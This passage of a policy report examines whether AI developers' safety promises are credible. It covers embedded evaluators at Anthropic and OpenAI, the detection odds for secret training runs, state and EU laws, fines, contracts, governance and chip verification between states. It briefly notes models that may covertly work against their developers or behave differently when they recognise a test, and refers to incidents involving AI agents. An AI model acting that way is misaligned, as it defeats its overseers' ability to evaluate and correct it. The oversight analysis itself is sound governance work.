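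Short breaches are harder to catch than long ones. If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they have a 34 per cent chance of discovering one that lasts four months, which is just enough to deter the developer in the first example. They have only a 27 per cent chance of discovering a three-month run, so a developer that can finish in that time will break its promise.

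Whether the developer keeps its word depends on its own estimate of d, the probability that a breach will be detected. An inspection it didn't expect may catch a breach but can't deter one. A planner therefore needs to know what the developer thinks others can see.

### What outsiders can see

Commitments differ greatly in how much anyone outside the company can check.

| Commitment | Evidence needed | What the developer loses by showing it |
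|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | The report, and the unpublished evidence behind it | Details that could help rivals or attackers |
| Hold back a release | The products on sale; internal tests, to show that another model was ready | Little for the products; the tests reveal what is coming |
| Delay a training run | Records of what the company's chips were doing | The size and timing of its next model |
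| Spend on safety | Accounts, staff lists and records of computing time | Its research priorities |
| Restrict internal use of a model | Logs of which jobs used it, and interviews with staff | Its research methods, and some of its employees' privacy |

Anyone can check whether a model is on sale. Spending would be fairly easy to check if developers published figures, and a monthly record of computing time would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's promised 20 per cent. The start of a training run and the internal use of a model leave almost no trace outside the company, so nobody could confirm Anthropic's delay.

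A company can publish its reports on time and still leave out important information. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside review only partly solves this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

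For a review in October 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A company that wanted to hide something could select the documents and prepare the answers, but it would be harder to keep them consistent with what several employees said in interviews, particularly if the company didn't choose the employees.

A developer loses much less by showing its records to an evaluator who keeps them confidential than by publishing them. For example, the evaluator can read the chip records and announce only that no large training run began before January. But the public must trust the evaluator to report accurately, and the developer must trust the evaluator to keep its secrets. Both problems came up in the autumn of 2026.

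### The promise of employee-like access

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

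Outlook India reports in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Altman made a matching promise to use evaluators with employee-level access to OpenAI's systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedded access matters. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently during it. The argument is a good one, but Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in it because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

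The two companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

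These fears are reasonable, but the safeguards would have drawbacks. An employee is less likely to speak openly to an evaluator in front of a manager. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

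The evaluators had published their own terms in a September letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that they had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest.

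| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is also at an early stage, with more limited rights.

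Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

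This comes close to what Amodei promised. Many employees of a large company can't see everything either, and the comparison with the risk assessment teams is more useful than one with an average employee. Hiding the architecture might prevent METR from explaining why a model behaves as it does, but shouldn't stop it from learning whether Anthropic had started a training run or used a new model too early.

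The team's small size is a more serious limitation. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Suppose they can read one in ten of the relevant records. If a breach appears in only one record, reading at random gives them a 10 per cent chance of finding it, well below the one in three needed in the first example. If it appears in five, the chance rises to 41 per cent. Good evaluators won't read at random, and employees can tell them where to look, so Krell is probably too pessimistic about large breaches, though he may well be right about small ones.

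### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and the evaluators published some of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
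| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyze the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

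The evaluators get useful access. OpenAI is giving them the source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that each task requires. It has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine its monitoring.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including findings on the internal-only models that it can't discuss in public. If Transluce found that one of those models was dangerous, it would tell the committee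 but couldn't tell OpenAI's rivals or the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo has access only to employees OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest others.

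The right to report a refusal is more useful than it may seem. If OpenAI refused to confirm one routine fact, readers would learn little, but repeated refusals on the same subject would look suspicious. OpenAI could still make its refusals uninformative by refusing to confirm harmless facts as often as damaging ones.

Critics said OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".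 OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may hold a grudge, but he also knew firsthand how the company dealt with evaluators.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027.

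Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI did not mention that commitment and presented the agreements as part of its duties under the September White House accord, which required independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, because an evaluator with a fixed list of questions, models and interviewees has less access than an employee, however good the questions are. OpenAI could still keep the pledge, since Altman set no deadline. But a planner who assumed in September that outsiders would soon be able to check OpenAI's conduct in general should now assume only that they can check a few claims about some of its models. None of the four tasks, as described, covers whether OpenAI has started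 a training run it promised to delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that neither company has fully kept the promise, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide. Anthropic has come much closer, though so far with only one evaluator.

### An invitation and a right of entry

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and decided what to show them. This weakens the assurance even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of all evaluators would catch a given breach 60 per cent of the time and the other half only 10 per cent. An evaluator assigned at random would catch it 35 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter a developer with T = 10 and F = 30. But a developer that planned to break its promise would choose an evaluator from the weaker half and face only a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

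A developer may also be able to dismiss its evaluators. If it loses 3 in reputation by doing so and nobody else can detect a breach, it can then gain 10 by breaking its promise, for a net gain of 7. The dismissal would at least be a sign to others that something might be wrong. They would have less reason for suspicion if the developer let the arrangement lapse at the end of an agreed six weeks, because everyone would have expected it to end then.

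The possibility of losing access can also influence what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reports that they told readers the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their candour makes the report more trustworthy, but other evaluators might not be so open.

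Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. An American bank can't choose its examiners, limit them to agreed questions or dismiss them, because the law gives them access to the bank's records. METR has a stronger position in one respect, since it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential.

A legal right of access doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what inspectors find. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Invited evaluators may also learn things that an inspector would not, because staff are likely to talk more freely to someone they regard as a colleague than to an official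 who can impose a fine.

Amodei now wants evaluators to have both access and a legal right to it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the legislation he outlined on 30 November would require developers to admit evaluators with "employee-like access" and would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Under such a law, a developer could no longer avoid an inspection by withdrawing an invitation, but it could still choose weak evaluators if the law let it select them.

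### Checking between rival states

A rival state is much less likely than a company to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei accepts that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance. Most research on this problem focuses on the chips and buildings that advanced AI needs, because they are harder to hide than code.

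Large computing sites are the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 high-end chips might use about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. It needs cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Since 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, has used satellite images and building permits to track the largest AI data centres and estimate their power. But an image can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers of an old one.

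Chip records could help find smaller sites. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so states could register each chip at the factory and let inspectors ask to see a random sample. If a state had secretly moved 2 per cent of its million registered chips elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 21 chips would have a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Asking to see 150 would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

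The inspectors would learn nothing about unregistered chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, so a register would have to cover its factories too.

Gaps of this size matter because a state that gathered 140,000 unregistered chips in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The same run would take about 29 days with 100,000 chips and about eight years with 1,000. Smuggled chips are probably too scattered and varied to be combined like this, but a treaty would have to greatly reduce the number of missing chips.

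States could also declare their large training runs and let inspectors check the declarations. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would log how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints match. This can show that declared chips did the declared work. But it would also expose the developer's data and methods, unless the check took place in a facility that both sides trusted.

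*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods that states could combine. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the methods were fully independent and each had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a breach, together they would have a 47 per cent chance. But many of the technical methods have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

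States would still struggle to detect research that uses few chips. If better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, and a treaty with a fixed threshold would not cover it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect because a model spends much of it generating text, as it does when serving customers. Inspectors who saw only power use and network traffic might not be able to tell the two apart.

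A promise about how to use an existing model is harder still to check. Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait means reading internal logs and judging what each job was for. METR may be able to do this inside Anthropic. The United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors read the research records of their most advanced laboratories, so an agreement on large training runs is a more realistic place to start.

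## Laws, contracts and company structures that penalise a breach

Inspectors and evaluators raise d, the chance that others notice a breach, but they usually can't impose F, the loss the developer suffers once the breach is noticed. If METR found that Anthropic had used a new model too early, it could tell the public but couldn't fine the company.

A developer faces a legal penalty for breaching a voluntary statement only if some rule applies to the statement, such as a statute, a contract or the ban on deceiving customers. Someone must also have the right to enforce that rule, choose to do so, and prove the breach. Suppose the fine is 30, but the enforcer acts on only half of the breaches it learns of and wins 60 per cent of those cases. The developer then expects to pay only 9 even if it is certain to be caught, so a gain of 10 is enough for it to break its word.

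### Laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They also may not make false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue to fine a company for violations, but employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting certain dangers.

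New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the other two as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

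The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of what a developer has promised. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

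| Law | Start | Maximum fine | Can the developer rewrite its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but signatories of the code must record their reasons and give the new version to the EU's AI Office |

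The state laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it sets thresholds and chooses safeguards, but it can set the thresholds where it likes, so it could lawfully publish a framework under which it would never pause. It can also loosen a strict framework before doing something the old version ruled out, and the public may not see the change for up to 30 days. The developer must publish its reasons for the change, which is some deterrent to a company that cares about its reputation.

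### Comparing the fines with the temptation

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about 16 minutes of revenue at that rate.

By the earlier rough estimate, a six-week delay would cost $400 million. If a framework required such a delay and Anthropic skipped it, the company would save that amount and risk a $1 million fine. Even if a court treated each of the 42 days as a separate violation, the fines would total $42 million, about a tenth of the gain. The fine alone would deter a breach only where the company had little to gain from it, as with publishing a report late.

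The EU's maximum fine could deter a breach. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of the year as in the first, the maximum, 3 per cent of its annual revenue, would be about $1 billion. That would outweigh a gain of $0.4 billion if the chance of having to pay it was above about 40 per cent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real threshold is probably higher. But the European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and losing European sales would remove part of what the company hoped to gain.

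A small fine could still hurt a developer by more than its amount. If California's attorney general proved that a developer had ignored its own framework, then customers, investors and other courts could use the finding against it. This may not be enough to deter a very profitable breach.

### A framework for the law and another for the public

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A developer can limit its legal exposure by putting stricter promises in a separate document, because breaking a promise that appears only there doesn't by itself violate this requirement. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

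For example, a company might promise in its legally required framework to test each new model before release, and in a voluntary policy to wait 14 days before using the model for research. The attorney general can sue if the company skips the tests, but skipping the wait would break a promise and probably not the law. Lying about the wait would be riskier than skipping it, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

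Mowshowitz sees the separate documents as evidence that Anthropic will write one version for the law and another "for real" when it needs to. A more favourable explanation is that if every ambitious goal could lead to a fine, cautious lawyers would delete them, and the public would lose promises the company might have kept. Anyone relying on a particular safeguard should still find out which document contains it.

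### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company would fairly clearly violate the Act if it falsely told customers that it tested every model for security flaws. The Act applies less easily to a promise to pause, because few customers choose a supplier because it is willing to stop work. A company that sincerely made such a promise and later dropped it openly has probably deceived nobody. The Act would also give little help to rivals that slowed down because they believed the promise, since they aren't the company's customers.

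The FTC usually needs two breaches before it can impose a large fine. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled in 2012. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. A fine that large could deter an AI developer, but a developer that expects a single lead to decide the AI race wouldn't worry much about a fine seven years away.

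On 30 September 2026 the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, a blog critical of the large developers, the investigation concerns how the companies disclosed and contained a series of incidents involving AI agents. The FTC plans to demand documents and to compel testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic executives and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. An investigation can uncover records that a company would not have shown an invited evaluator, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

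The people who run the agency affect which promises it enforces. AI Central reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. He may be keen to catch the developers in a false statement, but he is unlikely to insist that they slow down. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so its leaders also have reason to consider what the White House wants.

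### Misleading investors

Anthropic's prospectus exposes the company to larger and quicker penalties. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover roughly what they lost compared with the offering price, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall in the share price.

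The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported before Anthropic's share sale that the company could raise about $100 billion. If it sold $100 billion of shares and a false statement about safety later cut their price by 5 per cent, buyers could claim up to $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. This potential liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about present facts, such as whether it has postponed a training run.

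Investors have much less to sue over if Anthropic simply fails to make its AI safe. The Los Angeles Times quotes the prospectus: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose." That purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. As Mowshowitz noted, the prospectus does not commit the company to slowing down unilaterally, so a shareholder could hardly claim that Anthropic had guaranteed it would.

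In the same warnings, Anthropic told investors that training pauses might delay revenue, so a shareholder who loses money because of a pause will struggle to argue that the company hid the risk. Securities law therefore leaves Anthropic fairly free to keep or abandon its safety promises, as long as it accurately describes what it is doing.

### Contracts

If a developer breaks a promise it made in a contract, the other party can usually claim enough money to leave it as well off as if the developer had kept the promise. In the earlier example, the software company gained 2 if the developer kept its promise and lost 6 if it didn't, so full damages would be 8. The developer gained only 1 by withdrawing the model, so it would keep its promise if it expected to pay anything close to 8.

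Standard terms for cloud and AI services usually prevent such a claim by excluding lost profits and capping damages at what the customer has paid, often over the past year. If the software company had paid 0.5, the developer could gain 1 by breaking its promise, pay 0.5 in damages and still be 0.5 better off. An exit clause removes even this cost by making withdrawal lawful. If the contract lets the developer retire a model on 60 days' notice, the customer can rely on only 60 days, even if the sales staff talked about three years.

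The parties to a contract can agree on damages in advance, but American courts enforce the figure only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and not if it is meant purely as punishment. This is a problem for safety pledges, because the likely victims are members of the public who signed nothing and whose losses are hard to estimate. Someone without a contract who relied on a clear promise can sometimes recover money, but must show that the reliance was reasonable, which is difficult if the developer had written that it might change its policy.

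The largest contracts in Anthropic's prospectus could make its safety promises harder to keep. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available. If those fees are due whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, it would owe SpaceXAI about $4.3 billion over a six-week pause. Little of that would be wasted if the pause only delayed pretraining, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers. A longer pause that also stopped sales would leave it with much less money to pay the fees. Its suppliers could sue for unpaid fees, but nobody has a contract that would let them sue if Anthropic ended the pause early.

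### Who can stop Anthropic or OpenAI?

Both companies are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a scientist worried about a dangerous model cannot do so unless she owns shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

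Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and designed it so that the trustees would eventually choose most of the directors. If the chief executive wanted to start a training run before finishing the promised security work, the directors could forbid it. If they didn't, the trustees could try to replace the directors.

According to Mowshowitz, however, the founders can largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share, and can overrule the Trust if employees support them. He expects the Trust to take control only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run. Outside investors therefore can't dismiss the founders for keeping an expensive promise,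 but the Trust can do little to punish them for breaking one, so it makes their word only slightly more reliable. The employees may be the more important check, since the founders apparently need their support to overrule the trustees.

OpenAI has a stronger outside check. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change, so OpenAI made commitments to them. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, on matters of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt a model's release. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

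The committee could therefore stop the company from releasing a model that broke its safety framework. The Foundation's board could then replace the committee's members. When the arrangement began, every director of the Foundation except the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. So the Foundation's board was supervising a board with almost the same members, although OpenAI had promised that within a year it would add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board.

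The two attorneys general are more independent because voters elect them and OpenAI can't dismiss them. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings. But they would first have to learn of the breach, and a court might hesitate to second-guess a committee that had reviewed and approved a model. The undertakings guarantee that someone has the power to stop a release, but not that they will use it. Using legal power doesn't always settle the outcome either, since Altman returned within days of the board dismissing him in 2023.

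### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four measures. Each company would:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack other systems
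- have an internal team confirm that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. AI Central notes that it is only 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, leaving the companies to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

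According to AI Central, every company that signed the accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. If so, signing required little change, and an insincere company would have signed as readily as a sincere one. The accord is also vague enough to cover OpenAI's narrow agreements with its four evaluators.

Other laws might still attach a penalty to the accord. According to The Western Journal, the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Investors who were told the same might be able to sue. These penalties would apply to the false claim, so a company could skip the audit and avoid them by saying so.

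Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. If six companies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping their word, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one broke it.

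### Amodei's five proposals

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law that would require every frontier developer to follow several of Anthropic's voluntary practices. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principles in some detail.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release; require disclosure of serious incidents |
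| Testing and auditing | Have public agencies or licensed outsiders test models; let the government block unacceptably risky training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access close to an employee's |
| Limit on self-improvement | Impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps improve its successors |
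| Pacing | Let an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block only the deployment of models. Extending that power to training and internal use matters because a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. He also wants existing liability for harm to continue, so a company that followed every safety rule could still owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care.

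A blocking order would deter a developer more than most fines do, because it can also take away the gain. With T at $0.4 billion and a fine of $1 billion, adding a blocking order lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a breach from 40 per cent to about 29 per cent. But blocking is a weak deterrent without a substantial fine. If a developer that is caught loses only the forbidden model and $1 million, it will commit the breach unless the chance of detection is above 99.7 per cent.

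Mowshowitz supports the proposals but asks how a law could enforce them. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company such as xAI or Meta couldn't game, and says Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game one too if they chose. Others want a stricter law. Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

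### Do such laws favour large companies?

Some costs of complying with a law are similar for companies of any size. If audits, lawyers and security staff cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.06 per cent of its revenue, while a company with $100 million in revenue would pay 20 per cent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that burdens like these would stifle new competitors, because only wealthy, established companies could afford them. AI Central makes a similar criticism of the accord, which says it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happened, the signatories would have written rules they already met, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

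Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. In August, he said that regulating AI or distributing power widely was a "false choice", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. He pointed out that SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, both exempted companies below certain thresholds, and argued that stricter tests for the most advanced models could help challengers catch up.

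The thresholds are in dispute. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and 1 per cent of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train today's frontier models. But the framework Anthropic published in June, covered in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, also required a company to have $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A bill that kept this condition would cover very few small companies despite the low computing threshold, but the critics would have a strong case against a bill without it.

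Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or their uses. They point out that thresholds based on a model's training can quickly go out of date. A threshold based on a company's spending should last longer, and it would exclude a university or start-up that trained one large model cheaply.

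Exemptions address most, but not all, of the objection. A company whose revenue is about to reach $500 million would face $20 million in new costs, or 4 per cent of its revenue, which might discourage it from growing. Congress could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in. The American Conservative also objects that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. Having a public agency assign evaluators at random would reduce that concern. Anthropic's commercial interest in the law is a good reason to examine the drafting closely, but the law could still make promises more reliable, since a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

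### Laws can change too

Legislatures can repeal laws, and Congress can override state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a White House proposal to replace state AI laws with federal standards. If Congress adopted it without requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, the promises that SB 53 now makes binding could become voluntary again. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still have stricter laws in most areas.

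If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that legislators or courts will remove a duty, the duty has a 61 per cent chance of lasting three years. This is below the software company's threshold of 0.75, even before allowing for weak enforcement. But a developer can't remove a legal duty by itself. To escape SB 53, it would have to persuade legislators or judges, usually in public and against opponents who could argue back, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause with its own board's approval.

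## How often AI developers have kept their word

Laws and contracts penalize developers for breaking some promises. For the rest, a planner often has little evidence except the developer's record. Researchers and watchdog groups have compiled several of these records, which give very different impressions because they count different things.

### The White House commitments

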